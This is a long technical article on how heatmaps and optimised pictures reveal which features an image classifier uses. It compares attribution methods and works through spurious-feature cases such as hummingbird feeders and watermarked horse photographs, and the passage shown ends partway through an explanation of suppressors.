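# Heatmaps and optimised pictures as ways of finding which features an image classifier uses

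## The two kinds of picture and the questions they answer

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns a label from a fixed list, such as "hummingbird" or "fireboat". Engineers feed it labelled photographs, and a training procedure adjusts millions of internal numbers until the labels mostly come out right. Nobody writes the rules it follows, and it is hard to tell from the numbers which features it uses. High accuracy on test photographs doesn't show this either. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) cites a pneumonia detector that failed to carry over from one hospital to another because it had learned to identify the hospital an image came from.

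Researchers use two kinds of picture to find out which features a classifier uses. A feature here is any visual property (a shape, texture, colour or object) whose presence changes the classifier's score. A heatmap colours each region of a photograph by how much it contributes to the classifier's output. An optimised picture starts as grey or random pixels, which a computer changes step by step to raise a chosen output. Researchers also call heatmaps saliency or attribution maps, and optimised pictures feature visualizations.

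### From pixels to a score

A computer stores a colour photograph as a grid of pixels with three numbers each, so a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels is 150,528 numbers. The classifier is a neural network, a stack of layers that each compute new numbers from those of the layer before. A unit is a part of the network that produces such numbers. It can be a single neuron, a channel (one small detector that runs at every position in the image) or a fixed combination of neurons. A unit doesn't always represent a single concept. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article in the online journal Distill, shows a neuron that responds to two types of animal face and also to car bodies.

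The last step is plain arithmetic. Each class gets a raw score, its logit, and the class with the highest logit wins. For class $k$ and image $x$,

$$f_k(x) = \sum_j w_{kj}\,\phi(x)_j + b_k,$$

where $\phi(x)_j$ is the value of unit $j$ in the last layer but one, $w_{kj}$ is the weight that training gave this unit for class $k$, and $b_k$ is a constant. In ResNet-50, a network that much of this research uses, the sum runs over 2,048 units. If one of them responds to bird feeders and has a large positive weight for "hummingbird", then a feeder adds to the hummingbird score whether or not there is a bird.

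A further formula turns the logits into probabilities, but an analyst usually does better to use the logits directly. If "hummingbird" has a logit of 5 and its only rival, "bee", has 3, the probability of "hummingbird" is about 88%. If the bee logit falls to 0, that probability rises to about 99%, even though the evidence for a hummingbird hasn't changed.

Both kinds of picture are computed using the gradient. For each of the 150,528 pixel values, the gradient gives the ratio of the change in the logit to a small change in that value. If the ratio is 0.5, raising the pixel value by 0.01 raises the logit by about 0.005. A computer gets all the ratios in a single backward pass, a calculation that runs from the logit back through the layers to the pixels. The ratios hold only for small changes, so they don't reliably predict the effect of adding or removing a feature as large as a bird feeder.

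### Both pictures from one gradient

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) presented both kinds of picture in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. They trained one network on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes from ImageNet, a large public collection, then kept its weights fixed while making the pictures.

For the heatmap they chose a photograph $I_0$ and a class $c$. Close to that photograph, a linear formula approximates the logit:

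$$S_c(I) \approx w^T I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}.$$

In a linear formula, the size of a weight measures how much its pixel affects the score. The heatmap therefore gives each pixel a brightness equal to the size of its gradient, taking the largest of the three colour values. A small change to a bright pixel would change the score a lot. The gradient, and therefore the map, differs from one photograph to another.

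The optimised picture involves no photograph at all. Simonyan and his co-authors searched for the image that solves

$$\arg\max_I \; S_c(I) - \lambda \lVert I \rVert_2^2 .$$

They started from a blank image, computed the gradient, shifted the pixels in the direction that raises the logit, and repeated. The second term penalises extreme pixel values, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily. This penalty is a simple prior, an assumption about what images look like that the analyst builds into the optimisation. They also tried maximising the probability instead of the logit and got poorer pictures, which they attributed to the loophole in the bee example. *Feature Visualization* reports the same result but leaves open a more mundane explanation, that the probability formula just makes optimisation harder.

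Blandfort, Hees and Patton (2018), in *An Overview of Computational Approaches for Interpretation Analysis*, make the same division between heatmaps, which explain individual decisions, and prototypes (their word for optimised pictures), which give characteristic inputs.

### Where and what

In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) describe the difference between the two kinds of picture as "where" versus "what". A heatmap shows which pixels mattered, but not what about them mattered.

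Sometimes the location of a heatmap is enough to identify the feature. Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, show a unit whose most strongly activating photographs contain ground, water and sky. The heatmap falls on the ground, which leaves little doubt about the feature. For another unit, the heatmap covers both a cougar and some wires, so it can't show which of them the unit responds to. Singla and Feizi then altered the photograph to increase the unit's value, and the alteration brought out the wires. Even a heatmap that covers only one object can be ambiguous, since a bright patch on a bird's throat could be there for the colour, the texture or the outline.

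Optimised pictures have the opposite weakness. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) uses a photograph of an iguana that raises the logits of several classes in the network InceptionV1. The optimised picture for each of those classes shows a good example of the class, but it is hard to connect to anything in the iguana. The paper adds that practitioners use heatmaps far more, because they usually ask about a particular image, often one the classifier got wrong.

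Optimising a picture can separate the cause of a response from things that merely accompany the cause. *Feature Visualization* gives this as its main reason for using optimisation instead of collecting the photographs that score highest. If every high-scoring photograph contains both a hummingbird and a feeder, the collection can't show which of them raised the score.

### The hummingbird and its feeder

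Singla and Feizi distinguish core features, which are always part of the object, from spurious features, which tend to appear with the object but are not part of it. For a hummingbird, the beak is a core feature and the feeder is a spurious one. Their own example of a spurious feature is fingers in photographs of the class "band aid". Neuhaus and colleagues call a feature that merely appears with the class a correlated feature, and it becomes spurious only once the classifier uses it as a sign of the class.

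Neuhaus and colleagues found a feeder in 15% of ImageNet's training photographs of hummingbirds, and part of one in another 15%. No other class in the training set has hummingbird feeders, so a feeder is excellent evidence for "hummingbird" during training, and relying on it need not reduce accuracy on test photographs of the same kind. But classifiers also predict "hummingbird" for photographs of a feeder with no bird, and for photographs of bees on a feeder, where the feeder outweighs the bee. They call a spurious feature harmful when it can make a classifier predict the class on its own like this.

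Many spurious features are harmless by that standard. People use context too, and a classifier may be good enough if a feeder raises its hummingbird logit slightly, but never enough to make it predict "hummingbird" when there is no bird. Neither kind of picture can establish that a feature is spurious. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) point out in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* that this takes knowledge of the subject: one has to know some medicine to say that a hospital tag on a hand X-ray has no bearing on the patient's age.

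### Three jobs

People ask for an "explanation" of a classifier for quite different reasons. A doctor may want to know why a classifier flagged a particular X-ray. An engineer may want a list of the features a classifier uses to recognise hummingbirds. An auditor may want to find a fault that nobody has thought of yet, which is by far the hardest of the three tasks.

Adebayo and colleagues tested whether heatmaps could help an auditor detect that a classifier relies on a signal the auditor doesn't know about. They planted a signal (a hospital tag, a stripe pattern or a blurred background) in the training photographs of one class. They counted a classifier as faulty if it assigned more than 85% of other images to that class when the signal was added, and as normal if the figure stayed below 10% for every signal and class. Then they compared heatmaps from faulty and normal classifiers on images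 without the signal, since an auditor who doesn't know about the tag has no reason to pick images that contain it. The heatmaps did not reliably distinguish the faulty classifiers from the normal ones. They probably could not have done much better, because a heatmap can only colour what is in the photograph. When the images did contain the tag, the heatmaps highlighted it. Heatmaps can therefore help an auditor check for a signal they already suspect, but are a poor way to discover an unknown one.

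*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) uses a different measure and reaches a less bleak conclusion, that some explanations may detect unknown spurious correlations. It also notes that the field has no agreed way of comparing explanation methods, which probably explains part of the disagreement. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, support the more pessimistic view of ordinary heatmaps. They report shortcuts based on small image patches that these heatmaps failed to expose, but that they found by tracing a prediction back to regions of the training images.

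An optimised picture does not depend on the auditor's choice of photograph, which is its main advantage here, but it takes more computation than a heatmap. Neuhaus and colleagues computed 128 pictures for each class at 200 steps each, or 25,600 steps per class, while a simple heatmap takes one backward pass.

| Job | Picture | Data | Access to weights | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explain one decision | Heatmap | The photograph in question | Needed for gradients; methods that mask parts of the image need only the scores | One backward pass for a plain gradient map |
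| List what a class relies on | Optimised pictures of the units that feed its logit | None for the simplest kind; training photographs help in choosing units and checking the reading | Needed | Hundreds of steps per picture |
| Find an unsuspected fault | Optimised pictures of many units, with heatmaps as a check | Training photographs, and test photographs of the suspect feature without the object | Needed | 25,600 steps per class in Neuhaus and colleagues, plus about 45 seconds of a person's time |

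Some faults will not show up in either kind of picture. Adebayo and colleagues had the least success with the blurred background, and Singla and Feizi warn that their method may miss signals such as gender or race, which have no specific location in the image.

### Two things called noise

Researchers who call a picture noisy may mean that it has speckle, which is scattered pixels or fine grain with no visible order. They may also mean that it has extraneous signal, which is recognisable content that is not evidence for the class. The two problems have different remedies, and a picture with no speckle can still contain a lot of extraneous signal.

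Speckle isn't necessarily misleading. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) allow that scattered bright pixels in a gradient heatmap might be central to the decision, but they favour the explanation that much of the speckle reflects meaningless local variation in the gradient. When they gradually changed a photograph by an amount too small for a person to notice, the gradient at a single pixel varied sharply, although the classifier kept giving the right label. *Feature Visualization* reports that optimising a picture without any prior produces noise and fine repeating patterns. This speckle does raise the network's score strongly, even though nothing like it appears in photographs.

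Extraneous signal is more dangerous because it can be mistaken for a feature the classifier uses, as with the cougar under the heatmap. Some methods multiply the heatmap by the photograph, and Smilkov and colleagues observe that an edge in the photograph can then appear in the result even if the heatmap had no edge there. An optimised picture can also acquire false content from its prior. The most photorealistic ones use a prior that a second network has learned from real images, and Fel and colleagues consider it impossible to separate that network's contribution from the classifier's. Such a picture may be free of speckle and still leave the viewer unable to tell whether a beak in it came from the classifier.

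### Robust classifiers

Another way to get rid of speckle is to change the classifier. An ordinary classifier can give a wildly wrong answer after a change to the image that no person would notice. A robust classifier is one whose training penalised this: at each step the procedure looked for the small change that would do the most damage, and adjusted the weights to withstand it. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, write the goal as

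$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2 \le \varepsilon} \mathcal{L}_\theta(x+\delta,\,y)\Big],$$

with $\theta$ the weights, $\mathcal{L}$ the error on image $x$ with label $y$, and $\varepsilon$ the largest change $\delta$ allowed.

Robustness has a large effect on the pictures. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) write in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* that raising a class score generally yields a grainy version of the starting image with a standard network, whereas with a robust one the result resembles the class. Engstrom and colleagues got recognisable features from single units of robust networks with no prior in the optimisation. The same features came up from different starting images and also appeared in the test photographs that most activated those units, which is decent evidence that they were not artefacts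 of the procedure.

However, robust training reduces accuracy somewhat, so the classifier in use is often a standard one. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) finds that robust and standard classifiers may depend on very different sets of features, so an attractive picture from a robust classifier could be wrong about the standard one.

### Clear and faithful

A picture is clear if a person can read it easily, and faithful if it is true of the classifier. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) draw a similar distinction for language systems between how convincing an explanation is and how accurately it reflects the system's reasoning. They argue that people can't judge whether an explanation is faithful, because if they already knew how the system worked, they wouldn't need the explanation.

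Better performance by users doesn't test faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users learn to trust the nicer-looking explanations and make better decisions, although every explanation is false by design. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that faithfulness comes in degrees and needs its own tests. Those tests are still in dispute. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls faithfulness an open validation problem, because nobody can observe the decision process directly and the proxies rest on different assumptions.

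The argument applies fairly strongly to pictures. Simonyan and colleagues entered their heatmaps in a contest for locating objects and did respectably, with 46.4% error against 29.9% for the winner, which had trained on object locations. Smilkov and colleagues judged heatmaps partly by whether the highlights stayed on the object and off the background. If a classifier recognised hummingbirds by their feeders, a faithful heatmap would colour the feeder and score worse on both tests than an unfaithful one that coloured the bird.

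A fairer test changes what is in the image and checks whether the classifier's answer changes. Neuhaus and colleagues tested the feeder this way, after first identifying it with the help of optimised pictures from a robust classifier. They collected web photographs of feeders without hummingbirds and ran four ImageNet classifiers on them. The classifiers answered "hummingbird". In wider tests, they found that standard classifiers shared most of the spurious features they had detected in the robust one.

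## Making a heatmap

A heatmap is often the easiest way to form a suspicion about which features a classifier uses. Researchers need to suspect that a classifier recognises hummingbirds by their feeders, for example, before they can test it on feeders without hummingbirds. Every heatmap gives each region of a photograph a number, but the number means different things in different methods. In particular, a pixel can contribute much of the classifier's score even though small changes to that pixel don't affect the score.

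### The plain gradient

Written as a formula, the gradient map of Simonyan and colleagues is

$$M_{ij} = \max_{q}\left|\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_{ijq}}\right|,$$

where $S_c$ is the logit of class $c$ and $x_{ijq}$ is a colour value of photograph $x$ at row $i$ and column $j$. The map measures sensitivity. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, object that sensitivity doesn't really explain a decision. The gradient of a "car" logit shows which changes would make the image more or less like a car, whereas an analyst usually wants to know what in the image already counts as evidence for a car.

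The difference matters most when the score has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a tiny network with one input:

$$f(x) = 1 - \max(0,\,1-x).$$

The output rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and then stays at 1. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, although the input is entirely responsible for the output. If $x$ measured how much of a feeder was in view, the gradient map would leave the feeder dark when a lot of it was visible.

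Taking the absolute value discards the direction of the effect. Smilkov and colleagues found that this gave clearer maps on ImageNet, possibly because the direction often depends on lighting. For example, a dark ball on a bright background would have a negative gradient and a white ball on a dark background a positive one, though both are evidence for a ball. They also cap the values at the 99th percentile, because a few pixels have such large gradients that the rest of the map could otherwise look almost black.

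### Gradient times input

In a linear formula, a pixel with weight $w_i$ and value $x_i$ contributes $w_i x_i$ to the score. The equivalent for a neural network is

$$x_i \,\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i},$$

which costs no more than the plain gradient. The number is an estimate of the pixel's contribution to the logit. In a linear classifier the estimates are exact, but in a deep network they still come out as zero wherever the score has levelled off.

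They also come out as zero for any pixel whose value is zero. Smilkov and colleagues point out that if zero means black, the heatmap for a black ball on a white background will be zero across the ball, even when the classifier correctly recognises it. Simonyan and colleagues trained their network on images centred on zero, and with that encoding the pixels of average colour would come out as zero instead. The map therefore depends partly on an arbitrary choice of how to encode colours as numbers.

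### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues deal with the levelling-off problem by comparing the photograph with a baseline, an image $x'$ that contains no evidence for anything. They usually use a black image. The method fades the photograph in from the baseline, averages the gradient over the intermediate images, and multiplies the average by the total change in the pixel:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

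In the one-input example, as the input goes from 0 to 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying this average by the change in the input, 2, gives 1, which is the whole output.

The pixel scores obey a rule called completeness:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = S_c(x) - S_c(x').$$

If a photograph has a hummingbird logit of 5 and the black image has one of 0.2, the pixel scores sum to 4.8. An analyst can therefore add up the scores inside the outline of a feeder to get the feeder's share of the logit, which the plain gradient doesn't allow. (Sundararajan and colleagues apply the method to probabilities, but the scores add up the same way for logits.) In practice, a computer approximates the integral with a sum. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 gradient calculations usually bring the total within 5% of the correct value, and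 they advise checking the total and using more calculations if it is off.

The baseline should have a score near zero, but that is not enough. Somebody could imperceptibly alter a picture of a microscope so that its elephant score was zero, and the heatmap would then contain traces of the microscope. Sundararajan and colleagues accept either black or random noise for object recognition, and say that black may show edges more cleanly. But a black baseline still gives every black pixel in the photograph a score of zero, because the pixel doesn't change between the baseline and the photograph.

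Completeness fixes the total but not each pixel's share. Suppose the output is the smaller of two inputs, which rise from 0 and 0 to 1 and 3. Integrated gradients credits the whole output to the first input, because it is smaller all the way along. Another method, which averages over every order of switching the inputs on, gives each of them half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer is "somewhat subjective". *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) notes that any other path from the baseline to the photograph would also preserve the total. Such a path might treat two interchangeable inputs differently, and Sundararajan and colleagues had argued on those grounds that the straight path was uniquely justified. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), Lundstrom and Razaviyayn report that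 later papers found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they offer proofs from other sets of axioms. The total is probably more trustworthy than any single pixel's share.

### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM works with the channels of a late layer instead of with pixels. Each channel there has an activation map, a small grid of values that are high wherever the channel's feature appears. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, chose the last layer that still keeps track of position, because they expected its channels to respond to things like object parts. If $A^k$ is the activation map of channel $k$, with $Z$ cells, then

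$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \max\Big(0,\; \sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big).$$

The weight $\alpha_k^c$ is the average effect of channel $k$ on the logit. The heatmap $L^c$ is the sum of the activation maps, each multiplied by its weight, with negative cells set to zero.

Suppose there are two channels with 2×2 maps. One responds to a beak in the top left corner and has an averaged gradient of 0.5. The other responds to a bee's wing in the bottom right corner and has an averaged gradient of −1. For the class "hummingbird",

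$$0.5\begin{bmatrix}4&0\\0&0\end{bmatrix} - 1\begin{bmatrix}0&0\\0&2\end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix}2&0\\0&-2\end{bmatrix} \;\longrightarrow\; \begin{bmatrix}2&0\\0&0\end{bmatrix}.$$

The finished heatmap has one bright cell, on the beak. Selvaraju and colleagues drop the negative values because the cells with those values probably belong to other classes, and they report that the maps located objects less well without this step.

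Dropping the negative values loses information. In a network like ResNet-50, where each unit in the second-to-last layer is the average of an activation map, the cells add up to the logit (minus its constant) before the negative values are dropped. Here they add up to zero because the beak and the wing cancel out. The two channels together didn't raise the hummingbird logit at all, yet the heatmap shows a bright spot. An analyst can see evidence against the class by plotting the map before this step.

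Grad-CAM needs one forward pass and part of a backward pass, but its heatmap is coarse. ResNet-50 reduces a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels to activation maps of 7 by 7, so when software stretches the heatmap over the photograph, each cell covers a square $224/7 = 32$ pixels wide. If a beak and the spout of a feeder fall in the same square, they share one value. Published heatmaps look smooth because software blends neighbouring cells, which adds no detail. Even with the 14 by 14 maps of the older network VGG-16, Selvaraju and colleagues could locate a cat but couldn't tell why the network had answered "tiger cat" in particular.

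In the Grad-CAM paper, multiplying the Grad-CAM map by a pixel-level map from guided backpropagation gave finer pictures that showed the cat's stripes. But the paper also reports that the pixel-level map looks nearly identical for "cat" and "dog", so it is doubtful whether the stripes appear in the combined picture because they counted towards "tiger cat".

Grad-CAM's coarseness can hide a fault in the classifier. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) describes a network trained on more than 10,000 chest X-rays to detect COVID-19. Grad-CAM highlighted only the chest area. A slower method, which searches for pixels that lower the score when removed and restore it when present, sometimes highlighted characters printed on the X-ray. The network classified some patients' images as COVID-19 from the printed character alone, and it generalised significantly better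 after the researchers removed the characters from the data.

### Occlusion

Occlusion is the easiest method to understand. The analyst covers part of the photograph, runs the classifier again and records how far the score falls:

$$H(p) = S_c(x) - S_c\big(x^{(p)}\big),$$

where $x^{(p)}$ is the photograph with a patch covered at position $p$. Zeiler and Fergus introduced the method in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), sliding a grey square across the whole image. In most positions the square made little difference, but covering a Pomeranian's face greatly reduced the score for "Pomeranian". Bau (2024), in *Salience Maps*, calls the result very surprising for its time, since it was far from clear that a classifier would depend on such a small part of a photograph.

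Each number in the heatmap is the measured effect of covering one patch, and the analyst needs no access to the network's weights. The disadvantage is that the network must run many times. Moving a 32-pixel square 8 pixels at a time over a 224-pixel image takes 25 × 25 = 625 runs.

Sundararajan and colleagues warn that covering a patch of an image may lower the score simply because the network has never seen anything like the altered image. The edges of a grey or black patch can also act as features, so *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* recommends using a heavy blur instead and checking that the fully blurred image scores near zero.

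A small drop doesn't show that the patch was irrelevant, either. The same paper divided 5,000 ImageNet photographs into 7 by 7 grids and searched for small regions that alone kept at least 90% of the classifier's confidence. About 30% of the photographs had more than one such region, with the regions sharing at most one grid cell. If a hummingbird's head and the feeder are each enough for a confident answer, covering only the feeder will barely change the score, and an analyst could wrongly conclude that the classifier doesn't use it.

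Selvaraju and colleagues used occlusion as the standard for judging how faithful other heatmaps were. Over 2,510 photographs, the rank correlation with occlusion was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation, where 1 means the same ordering of regions and 0 means no relation. Even Grad-CAM's agreement with occlusion is weak for two methods meant to measure much the same thing.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

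Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the logit and hands it back through the network, one layer at a time, until it reaches the pixels. Each neuron divides its relevance among the neurons that fed it, in proportion to what they contributed:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\,R_j, \qquad z_{ij} = a_i w_{ij},$$

where $a_i$ is the value of neuron $i$ and $w_{ij}$ is its weight in neuron $j$. If a neuron has relevance 6 and two inputs contributed 2 and 1 to it, they receive 4 and 2. Nothing gets lost on the way, so the pixel scores add up to the logit, and a negative score marks evidence against the class. The whole calculation takes about as long as one backward pass.

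The simple rule produces very large relevance values when contributions nearly cancel. Contributions of 3 and −2.9 sum to 0.1, so a neuron with relevance 1 would pass back 30 and −29. Samek and colleagues describe two fixes. One adds a small constant to the denominator, so the relevance passed back no longer sums exactly to the neuron's own. The other divides the positive and negative contributions separately. The analyst has to choose between such rules, and the choice affects the map.

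Samek and colleagues compared the methods by altering the regions ranked highest in each heatmap and measuring the effect on the score. LRP did better than the plain gradient and an older method, deconvolution, on three collections of photographs. Some of the researchers had helped develop LRP, so independent tests are desirable. Sundararajan and colleagues have a more basic objection. Two networks can give the same output for every possible image and still have different LRP maps, because the rule depends on how each network calculates its output. This is a defect for an analyst who only cares about which features change the answer.

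### SmoothGrad

Gradient maps are usually full of speckle, and SmoothGrad is a simple way to reduce it. Smilkov and colleagues make $n$ copies of the photograph, add different random noise to each, and average the gradient maps $M_c$:

$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} M_c(x + \epsilon_k), \qquad \epsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2).$$

They got good results with $\sigma$ at 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, and saw little improvement beyond 50 copies. The same averaging works on integrated gradients and other gradient methods. Each number in the heatmap is the average sensitivity over many slightly different images, so strictly speaking it no longer describes the one photograph the classifier was given.

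Smoothing makes sense if the speckle is mostly meaningless variation, as Smilkov and colleagues believed, but they admitted they could not determine this in advance. They also allowed that the added noise might sharpen the maps for another reason, such as affecting different textures differently. They judged the results by eye, on a random sample of 200 images. If some of the speckle shows scattered pixels that the network uses, SmoothGrad removes true information and leaves a map that looks more trustworthy, so it is worth keeping the raw map next to the smoothed one.

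### Choosing a method

| Method | Computation for one photograph | Finest detail | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | One backward pass | A pixel | For a first look, or to find where small changes would matter |
| Gradient times input | One backward pass | A pixel | For rough contributions, if pixels with value zero are unimportant |
| Integrated gradients | 20 to 300 backward passes | A pixel | To divide the score among regions and check the total |
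| Grad-CAM | One forward pass and part of a backward pass | A 32-pixel square with a 7×7 map | To see which object or area counted towards a particular class |
| Occlusion | Hundreds of forward passes | The size of the patch | To measure the effect of a region, or when only the scores are available |
| LRP | About one backward pass, with special rules | A pixel | To separate evidence for and against a class |
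| SmoothGrad | About 50 backward passes | A pixel | To make a speckled gradient map readable |

According to Bau, Captum, a software library from Facebook Research, implements all of these methods, so trying several on one photograph takes little extra work. A reasonable routine is to start with Grad-CAM, use integrated gradients if the bright area contains more than one thing, and then cover the suspected feature to see whether the score falls.

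### Vision transformers

Many newer classifiers are vision transformers, which cut a photograph into small square patches. At each layer, the network updates the numbers for every patch with a weighted mixture of the numbers for the other patches. The weights are called attention. Integrated gradients and occlusion work on a transformer unchanged, because integrated gradients uses only the network's gradients and occlusion uses only its scores.

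Other methods use the attention weights, and *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes the main ones. Attention rollout combines the weights across all the layers to estimate how much each patch influenced the final result. It is simple, but the weights are the same whichever class the analyst asks about, so rollout can't distinguish evidence for a hummingbird from evidence for a bee in the same photograph. Transformer Attribution solves this by passing relevance back from a chosen class, much as LRP does. Iterated Integrated Attributions extends integrated gradients to the network's internal layers as well as the pixels. Elisha and colleagues credit it with state-of-the-art results on both transformers and older networks, though one of them helped develop it.

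Their main argument is that analysts should decide what they are asking before they choose a method. "Why husky?" and "why husky and not shih-tzu?" need different heatmaps. Fur texture may separate the two breeds but be irrelevant to why the classifier answered "dog" and not "cat". The simplest way to ask the comparative question is to compute the gradient of $S_A - S_B$, the difference between two logits, instead of the gradient of one logit. The comparative question is clearly better for the photographs of bees on a feeder that classifiers label "hummingbird", since the analyst wants to know what outweighed the bee.

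Elisha and colleagues test a comparative heatmap by blacking out the image pixels where it is brightest, from the top 10% to the top 90% in steps of 10%, and tracking the gap between the two classes' probabilities. Blacking out pixels produces unnatural images, as occlusion does, but they found the same trends with blurring and noise.

### The case for heatmaps

Heatmaps are worth making, even though they often colour regions that carry no evidence for the class and people don't always draw the right conclusions from them. A heatmap concerns a decision the classifier made about a real photograph, so it can be checked against that photograph. It needs no prior, although a baseline or a grey patch is a different kind of assumption. Most methods take seconds or less. Heatmaps have also exposed shortcuts that nobody had noticed.

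The best-known example comes from PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) used LRP to compare a deep network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older type that works from statistics of small image patches. Both were trained on the collection and had excellent accuracy on horses. The deep network's heatmaps fell on the horse and rider, but some of the Fisher vector classifier's fell on a copyright tag in the bottom left corner of the photograph.

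About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) explains that a program had collected the photographs from Flickr, where horse pictures very often had a copyright watermark. The organisers and participants of the PASCAL VOC competition had missed this for years. High test accuracy did not reveal the problem, since the test photographs had the same tags.

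Lapuschkin and colleagues then edited photographs to confirm that the Fisher vector classifier was using the copyright tag. Cutting the tag out of horse photographs significantly weakened that classifier's answer but left the deep network's virtually unchanged. Adding a tag to a photograph of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector classifier's answer from "car" to "horse". These edits are much stronger evidence than the heatmap alone, but without the heatmap, probably no one would have thought to add the tag to a photograph of a car.

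The case is compatible with the poor results of Adebayo and colleagues, because their photographs lacked the planted signal, while many of the horse photographs contained the tag. With a tag in one of every five horse photographs, an analyst who looks at ten at random has about an 89% chance of seeing at least one tag. The analyst would probably have missed a tag that appeared in only one photograph in a thousand.

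Heatmaps have also revealed shortcuts in deep networks. Selvaraju and colleagues trained VGG-16 to tell doctors from nurses, using 250 photographs of each from an image search engine. Its accuracy on new test photographs was only 82%, and Grad-CAM showed that it relied on faces and hairstyles. It also mistook female doctors for nurses and male nurses for doctors, which suggests that it was using gender. A bright patch on a face would not be enough to show this. The researchers found that 78% of the doctors in the training data were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After they added female doctors and male nurses, keeping the number of photographs the same, accuracy on a more balanced test set was 90%.

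Even experts can miss problems when they look at heatmaps one at a time. Lapuschkin and colleagues inspected heatmaps from their deep network for all 20 classes and found nothing wrong with its handling of aeroplanes. They then had a computer shrink the heatmaps and group similar ones, a procedure they call spectral relevance analysis. For the Fisher vector classifier's horses, this produced four groups: horses with riders, hurdles and other riding equipment, tags in upright photographs, and tags in wide ones. For the deep network's aeroplanes, it revealed a group of heatmaps concentrated on the borders of the image. The network accepted only square images, so the software had padded the photographs at the edges, and around aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue. The network had learned to use the padding as a sign of an aeroplane, and its output changed considerably when the researchers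 padded the photographs differently.

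## How background and object parts mislead the reader of a heatmap

The network used the blue padding around the aeroplanes, a background feature, so the heatmaps correctly coloured it. Heatmaps also colour background that carries no evidence for the class, and the two cases look alike. This extraneous signal has several causes, and a check that exposes one can miss another. A bright patch on the object itself is less suspicious but can still mislead, because the reader has to guess which property of that part the network used.

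### Irrelevant activations

Most image networks use neurons that add up their weighted inputs, pass the sum on if it is positive, and otherwise output zero. A neuron at zero blocks the gradient flowing back to the pixels, so a pixel can have a gradient only if some chain of active neurons connects it to the logit. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, suggest that the gradient reaches the background too easily because neurons respond to grass and sky as well as to the animal in front of them.

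Kim and colleagues tested how much the background matters on 100 photographs that the network had classified correctly, taken from CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. They outlined the object in each photograph, then blanked out the network's internal activations a few at a time, either inside the outline or outside it. After each step they measured the gap between the correct class's logit and the highest logit among the other classes. Averaged over 50 random orders, blanking out the object affected the gap far more than blanking out the background. Yet in the activation maps, the network seemed to retain object and background features about equally. The researchers judged this by eye and left counting the features to later work.

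In a second, more direct experiment, Kim and colleagues put the same 10 by 10 square of random pixels in the top left corner of every training photograph. Because the square was always there, it couldn't help the network tell a cat from a lorry, and test accuracy hardly changed. The gradient heatmaps still coloured the square, as did gradient times input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. The researchers add that this doesn't mean all speckle is irrelevant.

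Their remedy passes the gradient back only through neurons where activation times gradient exceeds a cutoff, typically set to keep the top 2% in each layer. This makes the maps much cleaner, but they judged the maps partly by whether the colour fell on the object, which doesn't test faithfulness. They also deleted the pixels that each method ranked highest, retrained the network and measured its accuracy. On a summary score where lower is better, their method got 0.5385, a random ranking 0.5562 and the plain gradient 0.5568. The plain gradient was therefore no better than chance at picking out the pixels that mattered, and their method was only a little better.

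To test whether the network relies on a background that is bright in the heatmap, an analyst can cover that background in the image and measure the gap between the top two logits. If the gap doesn't change, the network probably wasn't relying on the background, although the gap can also stay the same because a second feature is sufficient by itself.

### Suppressors

Covering the background can change the score even when the background isn't evidence for the class. The background may be a suppressor, which is an input that carries no information about the class by itself but that the classifier uses to cancel interference in another input.

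Take an image with two pixels, one on a bird and one on the background. Sunlight of brightness $b$ falls on both. The bird adds an amount $z$ to its own pixel, and only $z$ depends on the class:

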